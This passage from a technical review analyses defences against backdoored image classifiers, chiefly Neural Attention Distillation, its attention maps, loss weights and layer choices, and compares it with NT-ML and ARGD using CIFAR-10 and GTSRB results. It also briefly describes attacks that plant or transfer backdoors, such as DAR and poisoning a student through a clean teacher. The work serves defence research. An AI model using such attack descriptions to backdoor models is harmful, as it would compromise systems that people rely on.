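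The students' accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower than with a fine-tuned teacher, which Li and colleagues attribute to the teachers' own low accuracy. Every student was still 13 to 16 points more accurate than its teacher, so the students had evidently kept much of what they had learned before distillation and did not closely copy their teachers.

### Long training and repeated rounds

In Li and colleagues' 20-epoch runs against BadNets and CL, the student overfitted to its partly purified teacher. One would expect this from the loss, since the teacher's weights are a very good solution to it.

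Their remedy is to stop once held-out accuracy levels off. This is indirect, because clean accuracy does not show whether the backdoor is returning. The held-out images also have to come from a clean subset that is already small.

It is also unclear when the overfitting begins. On the published schedule, the learning rate would be only 0.000001 by epoch 11, too small to change the network much. Either the long run used a slower schedule, which Li and colleagues do not mention, or most of the overfitting happened in the first ten epochs.

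Running NAD several times did not help either. Li and colleagues repeated it for five rounds against BadNets, and the ASR never fell below its first-round level and sometimes rose by about 2 points. They suggest that one round already aligns the backdoor neurons with the benign ones and that further rounds make the network focus on the trigger again, but they do not explain how training on clean images could do this. A simpler explanation is that an ASR of about 4% leaves almost no room for improvement, and a change of 2 points is ordinary variation between runs. Five rounds against Trojan, where the ASR is still 19.63% after one round, would have been more informative.

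### Two explanations for the cleaner student

Li and colleagues attribute the student's weaker backdoor, compared with its teacher's, to two effects that add up. Fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthened its response to ordinary image content. The student learns this change by matching the teacher's squared-sum attention maps, and its own training on clean images weakens its response to the trigger further.

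The attention maps of triggered images support the weakening for BadNets but not for CL, where NAD's advantage over fine-tuning was largest. The experiments with newly trained teachers also fit this account poorly. Those teachers never had a backdoor to weaken and pass on, yet their students ended up about as clean as those of fine-tuned teachers. The ASR can therefore be low without accumulation, though accumulation may still occur.

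One could also infer from the published results, though Li and colleagues do not claim this, that strong matching first disrupts the student, which then relearns its task from clean data. In the BadNets run described earlier, the student lost nearly half its accuracy and almost all of its backdoor in the first epoch. By the third epoch it had regained most of the accuracy but little of the backdoor. The clean images and their labels helped it relearn the task but contained nothing that would teach it the backdoor again.

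The same experiment with the other attention maps that Li and colleagues tried fits this reading:

| Attention map | ACC after epoch 1 | ASR after epoch 1 | ACC after epoch 5 | ASR after epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, summed | 47.25 | 1.36 | 81.55 | 4.21 |
| Squared, averaged | 47.52 | 1.98 | 81.30 | 4.60 |
| Not squared, summed | 68.81 | 9.38 | 81.46 | 6.89 |
| Not squared, averaged | 66.72 | 11.81 | 81.50 | 12.28 |

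The runs that lost more accuracy at first ended with less of the backdoor, and all four recovered to nearly the same accuracy. Summing and averaging differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes, so the table contains two experiments, each run twice. The gap between 6.89% and 12.28% therefore gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. It is about as large as the gap between the squared and unsquared maps, so the table is weak evidence of a link between the initial loss of accuracy and how much of the backdoor is removed.

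Stronger support comes from methods that deliberately disrupt the network. Pang and colleagues use the untouched backdoored network as the teacher. The student is a copy with about 20% of its weights replaced by random values, mostly in the deeper layers. They then train it to match the teacher's output probabilities on 2,500 unlabeled clean images. Over six CIFAR-10 attacks, the average ASR fell from 97.18% to 3.74% and accuracy dropped by 1.15 points. NAD reduced the average ASR to 11.26% in the same comparison. A teacher with its backdoor intact can therefore produce a clean student if something else breaks the student's own backdoor first.

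Disrupting the network does not always remove the backdoor. When Pang and colleagues randomised only an early layer, plots of the network's features showed that it no longer separated the classes well but still linked the trigger to the target label. A fall in clean accuracy therefore does not prove that the backdoor is gone.

Fine-tuning without any teacher can also work if the updates are large enough. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found that a learning rate of 0.1 removed backdoors within one epoch but reduced accuracy, while small rates preserved both the accuracy and the backdoor. They therefore alternate between high and low rates. With only 10% of the clean data, a peak rate of 0.1 left Blend with an ASR of 98.8% on CIFAR-100, while a peak of 0.3 reduced it to 0.4%. Higher rates seem to be necessary when clean data is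 scarce, which could explain why Li and colleagues' plain fine-tuning failed against CL despite starting at 0.1. NAD uses the same learning rate but adds the attention distances to the loss, multiplied by a β in the hundreds or thousands, which probably makes the early updates much larger.

Some theory supports this, but only for a much simpler case. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), and that a large initial learning rate speeds up the removal. A neural network's loss has many minima, and the network can settle in one that keeps the backdoor. Large early updates may move it out of that minimum.

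In one of the four pairings, with the backdoored network as teacher and the fine-tuned copy as student, ASR barely fell, which is evidence against disruption as the whole explanation. The distance between two attention maps is the same whichever network is the teacher, so this student should have started with about as strong a push as the student in standard NAD. The content of the teacher's maps must therefore matter too. Perhaps a disrupted student recovers towards the maps or outputs it is trained to match, and on clean images a backdoored network's inner maps contain more of the backdoor than its outputs do. That would reconcile this result with the success of Pang and colleagues, who match only outputs.

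### An experiment that could separate them

An experiment could vary the disruption and the teacher independently, using the CL and Trojan attacks because the gap between fine-tuning and NAD is widest for them. In some runs, β would rise slowly from zero to keep clean accuracy from falling below, say, 75%, and training would continue until the attention distances were as small as in an ordinary NAD run. The student's ASR should fall as far as usual in these runs if it inherits a weakened response from its teacher, but much of the backdoor should survive if disruption is what normally removes it.

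Other runs would use no teacher, only a short burst of training at a learning rate high enough to lower accuracy to about 47%, followed by plain fine-tuning. An ASR near NAD's 9.18% for CL would mean that the initial burst matters more than the teacher. The experimenters would have to measure each teacher's ASR and repeat every run several times, because single runs vary so much.

### When a backdoored teacher passes its backdoor on

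The success of Pang and colleagues depends on clean images not revealing the backdoor, but an attacker can design a backdoor that clean images do reveal. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes such an attack, called DAR, in which the backdoor relies on a rule that clean images also support. Students that learn from a DAR teacher on clean data acquire the backdoor, and the ASR stays high. Giving the teacher's outputs less weight in the student's loss lowered the ASR in some settings but did not reliably prevent the transfer. These experiments show that a backdoored teacher is not necessarily safe even if it sees only clean inputs. They use ordinary distillation, so they do not show how well NAD would work against DAR.

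A defender who has examples of the trigger can use a backdoored teacher more safely. *TMT* (2026), a defence for robot-control models, freezes a copy of the backdoored model and records its actions on ordinary camera views. The student learns to take the same actions on both those views and matching views that contain the trigger, so it learns the correct response when the trigger is present. In NAD's setting, the defender has no examples of the trigger.

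### Attempts to build a better teacher

A clean and accurate teacher would be an obvious improvement, but it is hard to obtain. For language models, one earlier defence fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT, a widely used text model, on a large clean dataset. *BeDKD* (2025) points out that this is impractical where clean data is scarce. Recent adaptations of NAD often keep the original method of fine-tuning the backdoored network to make the teacher, as *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) does in extending NAD to networks that process graphs. *PFL-ALP* uses a different approach in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant purifies the shared model with NAD and adds knowledge from its own personalised model.

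Huo and Wolter let the teacher improve during distillation. In NT-ML, the defender trains two networks on a poisoned dataset. The first, the teacher, trains normally, so it is accurate but backdoored. The second, the student, learns from the teacher's output probabilities, leaving out the class given by each image's label. For an image of a dog with a trigger and the false label "truck", this removes "truck" and usually leaves "dog" as the most likely class. The student therefore learns a weaker backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the clean-label attack LC had an ASR of 45.89% against the student, compared with 99.97% against the teacher.

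The two networks then train together on a clean subset. The student matches the teacher's output probabilities, which helps its accuracy, while the teacher matches the student's activation maps:

teacher's loss = Σ_l ‖F_Sˡ − F_Tˡ‖² + β · CE.

The sum runs over the layers, and β multiplies the cross-entropy instead of the distances. The teacher's inner layers thus move towards those of the less backdoored network, so the teacher should become safer to distill from as training goes on.

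With 5% clean data, the average results over six attacks on CIFAR-10 were as follows, in per cent:

| Defence | ASR | ACC | ASR for LC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.19 | 84.39 | 54.37 |
| NAD | 11.97 | 86.90 | 44.86 |
| NT-ML | 3.30 | 88.02 | 1.92 |

On CIFAR-100, NAD reached a slightly lower ASR than NT-ML but lost much more accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of a better teacher, because NT-ML also starts from a less backdoored student and matches outputs and activation maps rather than attention maps. NT-ML also requires control over the original training, so a defender who has only downloaded a finished network cannot use it.

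A clean teacher would not protect a student whose training images are poisoned. In the attack described in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025), the attacker alters images so that a clean teacher assigns them the target label, then adds a trigger to them. The student learns to associate the trigger with that label. NAD likewise depends on its clean subset containing no poisoned images.

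## Choosing the attention map, the layers and the loss weight

### Attention maps against raw activation maps

Once the defender has a teacher, they still have to decide what the student should match and how strongly. When Li and colleagues tested the defense against BadNets, the ASR was 3.81% with attention maps and 98.44% with raw activation maps. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with activation maps, at 82.66% against 81.85%.

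Plain fine-tuning left the same backdoor with an ASR of 17.18%, so matching raw activations did worse than using no teacher and seems to have protected the backdoor. But Li and colleagues tested only one attack, and they do not say what β they used for the activation maps or whether they normalised the maps. A badly scaled loss could account for part of the gap. Huo and Wolter's NT-ML also matches activation maps, yet it ended with a low ASR on CIFAR-10.

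Attention maps also did better than activation maps in attention transfer, where the aim was accuracy. Zagoruyko and Komodakis compared the two in four pairs of networks, and attention maps gave the lower error each time. In one pair, the 40-layer teacher had the same number of channels as its 16-layer student, so the student could match the teacher's activations directly, as in NAD. Matching activation maps lowered the student's error only slightly, from 8.77% to 8.62%, while matching attention maps lowered it to 8.25%.

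Li and colleagues prefer attention maps mainly because adding the channels combines a trigger's scattered effect into one measurement and passes a gradient even to backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate. They also say that attention maps are easier to match because they are smaller. For one CIFAR-10 image, the three residual groups of WRN-16-1 produce 28,672 activation values but only 1,344 attention values.

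The first reason applies to triggered images, but distillation uses only clean images, which have no trigger effect to gather. Adding up the channels could still help indirectly if the neurons that respond to the trigger also respond to parts of ordinary images.

### Whether dormant neurons receive a gradient

The second reason fails for a completely silent neuron, because the derivative of the squared-sum map is zero at zero activation. Leaving out the square does not change this, because the absolute value has no derivative at zero and the usual software uses zero in its place.

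However, a faint neuron does receive some gradient, and faint outputs are normal in WRN-16-1 at the three points where NAD computes its maps. Wide residual networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, at the start of each block rather than the end. The output of a residual group can therefore be negative and is seldom exactly zero.

Inside the blocks, a neuron can output zero on every clean image. Its incoming weights then receive no gradient, because ReLU passes none back when its input is negative. Its outgoing weights receive none either, because their gradient is proportional to the neuron's output. With Li and colleagues' settings, weight decay still shrinks these weights, but by less than 1% over the whole run. Distillation probably affects the neuron mainly through changes in earlier layers, which may alter its input.

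Two further observations count against the second reason as the main explanation. First, if the student matches raw activations by squared difference, the gradient for a neuron at the group's output is proportional to F_S − F_T, the student's output minus the teacher's. A neuron that outputs zero in the student therefore still receives a gradient whenever the teacher's output differs. By this argument, raw activation maps should weaken dormant neurons more effectively than attention maps. Second, the unsquared sum gives a weakly active neuron as large a gradient as a strongly active one, so it should remove more of the backdoor than the squared sum, but in Li and colleagues' runs it removed less.

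A different explanation is that attention maps leave the student more freedom. The teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student's starting network, so their channels probably remain similar on clean images. A student that has to match all 28,672 values can do so by staying close to its starting weights, where the backdoor is intact. Matching 1,344 sums leaves the individual channels free to change. Activation maps gave higher clean accuracy, which is consistent with the student's weights changing less, and removing a backdoor generally requires them to change to some extent. Measuring how far the weights move with each kind of map would test this explanation, but Li and colleagues do not report that distance.

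### Four formulas that are really two

Li and colleagues tried four attention maps against BadNets, but only two are distinct after normalisation, which removes the constant factor between a sum and a mean. They nevertheless say that averaging has its own effect, aligning the centre of the backdoor neurons' activation with that of the ordinary neurons.

With the same starting weights and the same sequence of images, the sum and the mean should produce the same student. The 5.4-point gap between the two unsquared maps after five epochs must therefore come from random differences between the runs or from code that doesn't match the formula.

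Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because it is only about 0.3 points for an ASR near 10% measured on 9,000 triggered images. The two students themselves must have differed. Their ASRs were 2.4 points apart after the first epoch and 5.5 after the second, and they stayed 5 to 6 points apart from then on, presumably because the falling learning rate left little room for change. The later epochs therefore do not independently confirm the earlier ones. For the squared maps, the gap between mean and sum was below one point at every epoch.

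NAD's repeated results against BadNets range from 3.81% to 4.77%, so they vary by about as much as the squared pair does. A one-point difference between two defences is therefore weak evidence that either is better. NAD's 6.7-point lead over plain fine-tuning on SIG is harder to judge without repeated runs, but its lead on CL is far too large to be this kind of noise.

Unlike averaging, squaring changes the map. Suppose that at one position a single channel outputs 4 and the rest output 0, while at another position 16 channels output 0.5 each. The plain sum is 4 at the first position and 8 at the second, but the sum of squares is 16 at the first and 4 at the second. Squaring therefore gives more weight to a strong response in one channel than to a weak response spread across many. If the main benefit of attention maps were combining trigger effects scattered across channels, as Li and colleagues'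 first reason implies, the plain sum ought to be the better choice.

For ordinary attention transfer, the formula hardly matters. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report the median error of five runs for each of these maps:

| Attention map | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.77 |
| Sum of absolute values | 7.99 |
| Sum of squares | 7.93 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 8.09 |
| Largest absolute value | 8.08 |

NAD takes the sum of squares from earlier work, where it was chosen for simplicity. The BadNets runs give no strong reason to change it, but nobody has shown that it is also best for attacks that are harder for NAD to remove, such as Trojan.

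### Which layers to match

Li and colleagues compare maps after each of the three residual groups, a placement that also comes from attention transfer. Zagoruyko and Komodakis suggest matching after every residual block if teacher and student have the same depth, and after every group if they do not. NAD's usual teacher has the same depth as the student, so a defender could match all six blocks of WRN-16-1. However, matching by group also works with a deeper or shallower teacher.

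In the networks that Zagoruyko and Komodakis examined, early layers responded most to edges and other sharp changes in brightness, while later layers responded to distinctive parts and then to whole objects. A small checkerboard could affect any of these levels, and in Li and colleagues' backdoored networks it dominated the attention maps of all three groups.

After purification, the defences' attention maps differed most in the third group. For the CL attack, in the parts of the image without the trigger, NAD's map was stronger than that of mode connectivity repair. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that NAD works better in the deeper layers. But a change in an early layer affects every later one, so the difference could have started earlier in the network, and it does not show that matching the third group is what removes the backdoor.

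Matching one group at a time would help to settle this. Li and colleagues did not try it, but Zagoruyko and Komodakis did for attention transfer. The student's error was 8.77% with no matching and 7.93% when they matched all three groups. Matching only the first group gave 8.11%, only the second 7.96%, and only the third 7.97%. Either of the deeper groups alone therefore provided about 95% of the benefit of matching all three, and the first provided nearly 80%. When they fine-tuned larger networks on birds and indoor scenes, they froze the first group and matched only the last two.

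These results concern accuracy, and removing a backdoor may depend on different layers. Pang and colleagues' results suggest that it depends on the deeper ones, since their method worked when it randomised mostly deep layers but not when it randomised only an early one.

Three maps also do not cover every architecture evenly. BackdoorBench's PreAct-ResNet18 has four residual groups, like the standard ResNet-18, but the benchmark provides only three weights for NAD (beta1, beta2 and beta3), so at least one group presumably goes unmatched.

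### What β measures

The values of β are surprisingly large. Li and colleagues tried 0, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000, while Zagoruyko and Komodakis used a weight of about 0.1 in almost the same printed formula. They got this weight by dividing 1,000 by the number of values in the attention map and by the batch size.

This suggests that NAD's β is the 1,000 before the division. The code probably averages the squared differences over all values in the map, whereas the printed formula takes the length of the difference. The term for one map would then be

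β · d² / (H · W)

instead of β · d. Suppose that the student and teacher are a distance of 0.1 apart after each group, and that the weights are 500, 1,000 and 1,000, as in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. With the printed formula, the distances add 250 to the loss. With averaged squares, they add

500 · 0.01/1,024 + 1,000 · 0.01/256 + 1,000 · 0.01/64 ≈ 0.005 + 0.039 + 0.156 = 0.20.

The cross-entropy is typically a few tenths, so only the second version balances the two parts of the loss. With the printed formula, the labels would have little effect on training at any positive β that Li and colleagues tried. With averaged squares and β = 50,000 for all groups, the distances in this example would add about 10 to the loss, which would be consistent with the severe drop in accuracy they found at this value.

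If the code works this way, the distances enlarge the student's early updates much less than a β in the thousands implies. The gradient also shrinks as the two maps approach each other, because the derivative of d² is 2d. With the printed formula, a nearly correct map would receive as large a gradient as a badly wrong one.

Averaging also changes the balance between layers. The map from the third and deepest group has 64 values and the first group's has 1,024, so with equal weights the same distance counts 16 times as much in the third group. With a weight of 1,000 for the third group and 500 for the first, it counts 32 times as much. NAD on WRN-16-1 would then depend mainly on the third group, even though the formula appears to treat all groups alike. The same β would have a different effect on a network with different-sized maps.

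### How sensitive NAD is to β

Li and colleagues found that a larger β generally removed more of the backdoor but could reduce accuracy. With β at 50,000, the student lost more than 50 points of clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off on PreAct-ResNet18, where too much weight on distillation severely reduced accuracy and the Blend backdoor survived without distillation.

The most detailed figures come from Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), who propose a defence that works during training and compare it with NAD in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*. For each of six attacks on four datasets, they ran NAD with eight values of β and reported the result they considered best. The table gives some of their ResNet-18 results, with ASR followed by ACC in each cell, both in per cent.

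| β | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-10, WaNet | GTSRB, BadNets | GTSRB, Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 / 94.9 | 99.9 / 93.6 | 100 / 97.6 | 99.4 / 97.2 |
| 500 | 12.9 / 90.6 | 21.8 / 89.2 | 0.2 / 97.1 | 99.9 / 96.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 / 89.7 | 11.8 / 87.5 | 0 / 96.8 | 99.5 / 96.8 |
| 1,500 | 4.6 / 88.2 | 13.1 / 83.1 | 0 / 96.5 | 99.9 / 96.3 |
| 2,000 | 6.9 / 84.7 | 6.7 / 71.3 | 0 / 93.5 | 99.3 / 96.2 |
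| 2,500 | 4.5 / 83.1 | 8.1 / 64.3 | 0 / 19.7 | 99.1 / 96.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.7 / 32.2 | 6.3 / 40.2 | 0 / 6.9 | 62.4 / 93.3 |
| 7,500 | 5.1 / 18.2 | 4.1 / 25.7 | 1.2 / 5.7 | 1.2 / 55.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 / 20.8 | 10.4 / 23.9 | 0.7 / 5.9 | 0 / 10.3 |

On GTSRB, no single β works for both attacks. At β = 2,500, the network with the BadNets backdoor loses almost all its accuracy, while the Blend backdoor remains almost fully effective. For Blend, none of the eight β values gives both a low ASR and a high accuracy.

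The bottom rows also show why a low ASR can be meaningless. A network with 6% accuracy on GTSRB may be predicting the same class for nearly every image, since the most common signs each make up about 6% of the test set. If so, its ASR is close to zero unless that class is the target label.

Suitable values of β do not carry over between networks. In Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a β of 5,000 reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 backdoored with BadNets to 32.2%. Li and colleagues used a β of 20,000 on a WRN-16-1, against a version of BadNets with the trigger in the centre of the image, and accuracy stayed at 80.4%. The two groups' training settings may also have differed, so architecture may not fully explain the gap.

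In some of Gao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell sharply whatever the value of β. Against the clean-label attack on GTSRB, it was below 6% at every value. This result lowers NAD's average accuracy on GTSRB to 80.5%, compared with 95.9% over the other five attacks. On a set of 30 people's faces, where 5% of the training data is only 450 images, accuracy fell from about 91% to between 26% and 56%, with no consistent relation to β.

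### Choosing β without knowing the attack

A real defender sees only the accuracy, not the ASR they would need to pick a good β from a table like the one above. At β = 1,000, accuracy is 96.8% in both GTSRB columns, but one backdoor is gone and the other is intact.

Li and colleagues therefore suggest using only clean accuracy to choose β, raising it until accuracy falls below an acceptable limit. They argue that this is reliable because a larger β always removes more of the backdoor. In Gao and colleagues' results for WaNet on CIFAR-10, however, the ASR rose from 11.8% to 13.1% when β increased from 1,000 to 1,500, although a difference that small may be noise.

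One can still test the rule on their figures. Suppose that the defender accepts a loss of up to 10 points and takes the last β before accuracy falls further than that. On CIFAR-10, this gives the following results over the six attacks, next to two alternatives:

| How β is chosen | Average ASR (%) | Average ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' choice for each attack | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| Largest β that costs at most 10 points of accuracy | 6.9 | 86.7 |
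| 1,000 for every attack | 8.9 | 87.0 |

The rule does nearly as well as choosing β with knowledge of the ASR, and it keeps more accuracy. Even a fixed β of 1,000 does not do much worse. Gao and colleagues evidently prioritized a low ASR. For WaNet they chose β = 2,000, which lowered the ASR by 5 points and accuracy by 16 points compared with β = 1,000. Their average therefore overstates how much NAD has to reduce accuracy.

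However, the result depends heavily on the limit. If the defender accepts an accuracy loss of at most 5 points, the rule leaves an ASR between 10.5% and 21.8% for four of the attacks. For the other two, even the smallest β lowers accuracy by more than 5 points. The defender has no way to tell which limit will remove the backdoor while keeping the network useful.

On GTSRB, the rule fails for some attacks even with the looser limit. It leaves an ASR of 62.4% for Blend, with an accuracy of 93.3%, and 47.1% for WaNet, with an accuracy of 96.5%. Gao and colleagues chose the same values of β as the rule for both attacks, so knowing the ASR did not help them much either. They could at least see that the backdoor had survived, while a defender would see only that the network had kept nearly all its accuracy.

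Measuring accuracy is also harder for a defender than for a researcher with 10,000 test images. A defender with 2,500 clean images might set aside 500 for testing, which leaves only 2,000 for training. At an accuracy of 85%, the sampling error on 500 images is about 1.6 points, which makes a limit of 5 points difficult to apply.

A defender could also plant a known backdoor in a copy of the network and tune β until NAD removes it. The GTSRB results suggest that this β might not remove a different backdoor. A defender who tuned β on BadNets would settle on 2,000 or less, at which Blend still has an ASR above 99%.

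Wu and colleagues reject tuning for each attack. They argue that even an exhaustive search would not show a defender which settings to use in practice, and that sensitivity to the settings is part of a method's performance. Their benchmark keeps each defence's settings fixed across attacks, datasets and networks. This is closer to the defender's position, but it has its own bias. NAD's developers mainly used WRN-16-1, and the benchmark applies their recommended weights to much larger networks. A poor result there may mean that NAD cannot remove the backdoor, or only that β was wrong for that network. For Refool on GTSRB, Gao and colleagues measured an ASR of 72.4% at β = 1,000 and 1.4% at β = 2,000.

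## Attention relation graph distillation

NAD compares each of the student's attention maps only with the teacher's map at the same depth. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that this ignores how maps at different depths, which they call orders, relate to each other. They think this limits NAD because defenders usually have little clean data.

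Attention relation graph distillation (ARGD) follows NAD's procedure, including the fine-tuned teacher, but changes the loss. For each image, ARGD treats a network's attention maps as the nodes of a graph and the distances between them as its edges. Training moves the student's graph towards the teacher's.

### Origin in model compression

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Distillation via Instance Relationship Graph*, wanted small student networks to learn from larger teachers with a different architecture. A student and its teacher can produce very different features for the same image, which makes the teacher's features hard to copy. But in both, the features of two trucks are usually closer together than those of a truck and a frog. Liu and colleagues therefore built a graph for a layer, with the images in a training batch as nodes and the squared distances between their features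 as edges. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's distances.

They also added a term that trains the student to match the teacher in how far each image's features move between one layer and another. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 88.36% accuracy on its own, 89.15% with attention transfer, 90.28% with the distances between images, and 90.69% with both those distances and the movement between layers.

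Xia and colleagues cite this work as their inspiration, but each edge in their graph joins two maps of the same image at different depths. Such an edge is therefore more like the movement term than like the edges of the 2019 graph.

A batch of N images contains N sets of features but on the order of N² relations between images. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why their lead over other methods roughly tripled when the student trained on only a tenth of CIFAR-10. That explanation does not apply to ARGD, because ARGD does not compare images with each other. For a network with three residual groups, it adds three distances per image, so the extra information grows only in proportion to the number of images.

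### Building the graph

WRN-16-1 has three residual groups, so its graph has three nodes. Each node is an attention map computed as in NAD, except that ARGD averages over the channels instead of summing them. The teacher's maps are T₁, T₂ and T₃, and the student's are S₁, S₂ and S₃.

An edge joins every pair of nodes within a network, which gives three edges. On CIFAR-10 the maps measure 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8, so ARGD first resizes the smaller map of a pair to match the larger one. Each value of the 8×8 map, for example, then covers a 4×4 block of the 32×32 grid. The edge is the Euclidean distance between the two grids:

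e_T(i, j) = ‖ρ(T_i) − ρ(T_j)‖₂,

where ρ is the resizing. The student's edges e_S(i, j) use the same formula with S in place of T. Xia and colleagues describe an edge as a measure of similarity, but a larger value means that the two maps are less alike.

These edges stay within one network. To relate each student map to all the teacher's maps, ARGD also gives every map an embedding vector, a short list of numbers that summarises it. It shrinks the map by averaging neighbouring values, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, and applies an activation function. If u_j is the vector for student map j and v_i the vector for teacher map i, the relation weight between them is

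r_ij = exp(u_jᵀ B_i v_i) / Σ_m exp(u_jᵀ B_m v_m).

B_i is another matrix of weights, and m runs over the teacher's maps. The formula is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a student map has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the three teacher maps, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### The three losses

The node loss is the average of d₁, d₂ and d₃, the normalised distances between student and teacher maps that NAD uses:

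L_node = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) / 3.

Xia and colleagues therefore describe NAD as ARGD with only the node loss, which makes the student copy where in the image each group responds.

The edge loss compares the edges of the two graphs:

L_edge = (1/3) · Σ_{i<j} (e_T(i, j) − e_S(i, j))².

It makes the student copy how much the response changes from one depth to another.

The embedding loss compares every student map with every teacher map, using the relation weights:

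L_emb = Σ_i Σ_j r_ij · ‖ρ(T_i) − ρ(S_j)‖₂.

It pulls each student map towards the teacher maps with the largest relation weights, including maps from other depths.

The total loss adds all three to the cross-entropy:

L = CE + L_node + L_edge + L_emb.

The formula has no counterpart to NAD's β, so every term has a weight of 1. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, tuned the weights of their graph terms and chose 0.005 for both the distances between images and the movement between layers.

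### What the extra losses can add

If the student's attention maps were identical to the teacher's, its edges would be identical too, so the edge loss adds no requirement beyond matching the maps. While the maps still differ, the edge loss changes which errors are penalized most.

Suppose each map has only two positions and both of the teacher's normalised maps are (0.71, 0.71), so the distance between them is zero. One student has (0.6, 0.8) at both depths. Another has (0.6, 0.8) at one depth and (0.8, 0.6) at the other. Every student map is about 0.14 away from the teacher's, so the two students have the same node loss. The first student's maps are identical to each other, so its edge loss is zero. The second student's maps are 0.28 apart, which gives a squared error of 0.08. The edge loss penalises errors that differ between depths but ignores errors that all depths share.

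The edges can also carry information about activation strength. The node loss removes this information by normalising the maps, but the printed formula for the edges does not normalise them. Doubling every activation in the student's second group would therefore change the distances from the second map to the other two. Xia and colleagues do not discuss this difference, and it is unclear whether they intended it.

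The embedding loss has a possible weakness. If training adjusts the matrices behind the relation weights to reduce the loss, it can do so without changing the student's attention maps. Suppose that a student map is 0.1 away from the teacher's map at the same depth, and 0.9 and 1.0 away from the other two. With the weights from the earlier example, its share of the loss is

0.67 · 0.1 + 0.24 · 0.9 + 0.09 · 1.0 ≈ 0.38.

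If the score for the nearest map rises from 2 to 5, its weight rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to about 0.12. The teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student's starting network, so the nearest teacher map is likely to be the one at the same depth. The embedding loss may therefore become more like a second node loss. Xia and colleagues do not report the learned relation weights, which would show how far this happens over 10 epochs.

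### The edge loss on a BadNets image

Xia and colleagues computed the graphs for one image with the BadNets trigger. They give two of the three edges:

| Network | Groups 1 and 2 | Groups 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.890 | 0.873 |
| NAD student | 0.984 | 0.734 |
| ARGD student | 0.913 | 0.794 |

For the NAD student, the squared errors add up to

(0.984 − 0.890)² + (0.734 − 0.873)² ≈ 0.009 + 0.019 = 0.028.

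For the ARGD student, they add up to

(0.913 − 0.890)² + (0.794 − 0.873)² ≈ 0.001 + 0.006 = 0.007.

On these two edges, ARGD's student is therefore about four times closer to the teacher than NAD's by this measure. This is expected, since ARGD trained its student to match edges and NAD did not. The match extends to an image with a trigger, although the student saw only clean images during distillation. But this is a single image, and a closer match to the teacher is useful only if the teacher handles triggered images well. It probably did here, because plain fine-tuning left this backdoor with an ASR of only 4.56%.

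In the example, the edge loss would be 0.028 divided by three, or about 0.009, plus something for the missing edge. With a weight of 1, it would be very small next to a cross-entropy of a few tenths, so the large benefit that Xia and colleagues attribute to it is surprising.

### Results against six attacks

The main comparison used WRN-16-1, 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data and 10 epochs of distillation. Each cell gives ASR, then ACC, in per cent.

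| Attack | No defence | ARGD | NAD | MCR | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 80.08 | 2.10 / 79.81 | 3.62 / 77.98 | 3.12 / 78.99 | 4.56 / 77.16 |
| Trojan | 99.81 / 80.04 | 1.97 / 79.60 | 2.91 / 77.03 | 2.56 / 77.76 | 3.57 / 78.06 |
| Blend | 79.42 / 82.76 | 0.12 / 80.47 | 2.33 / 79.09 | 70.06 / 77.10 | 3.08 / 80.08 |
| SIG | 99.98 / 82.43 | 1.83 / 80.56 | 11.78 / 79.63 | 3.69 / 81.52 | 9.12 / 79.08 |
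| CL | 45.94 / 82.43 | 5.32 / 80.18 | 9.56 / 79.66 | 16.56 / 79.25 | 11.42 / 81.24 |
| Refool | 100 / 82.22 | 3.12 / 81.67 | 4.02 / 80.87 | 8.94 / 79.99 | 5.96 / 80.23 |
| Average | 87.53 / 81.66 | 2.41 / 80.38 | 5.70 / 79.04 | 17.49 / 79.10 | 6.29 / 79.31 |

ARGD had the lowest ASR against every attack. It also kept slightly more accuracy than NAD each time, by an average of 1.34 points. ARGD's results levelled off at about the fifth epoch, one or two epochs before those of NAD and plain fine-tuning.

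The test left little room for improvement, though. Plain fine-tuning already reduced the average ASR to 6.29%, compared with the 37.36% that Li and colleagues measured on networks with lower poisoning rates. The CL backdoor worked on fewer than half of the triggered images even before any defence.

A clean network with 80% accuracy would have an ASR of about 2.2% from ordinary errors alone. ARGD's average ASR is almost exactly that, and NAD had already come close to it on Trojan and Blend. NAD's remaining ASR was highest on SIG and CL, and these two attacks account for 72% of ARGD's total lead over NAD. On SIG, NAD did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, while ARGD reduced the ASR to 1.83%. This is the clearest individual result in ARGD's favour, but it comes from one reported figure per method.

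### Relative and absolute improvements

The abstract reports that ARGD reduces ASR by up to 94.85% compared with NAD. This is a relative figure from the Blend attack, where the ASR fell from 2.33% to 0.12%:

(2.33 − 0.12) / 2.33 = 94.85%.

The absolute difference is 2.21 percentage points. Out of 9,000 triggered test images, the student would assign about 210 to the target class with NAD and 11 with ARGD. NAD's result was already about what ordinary errors would produce. An ASR of 0.12% may mean that the student has learned to avoid the target class when the noise pattern is present, rather than to ignore the pattern.

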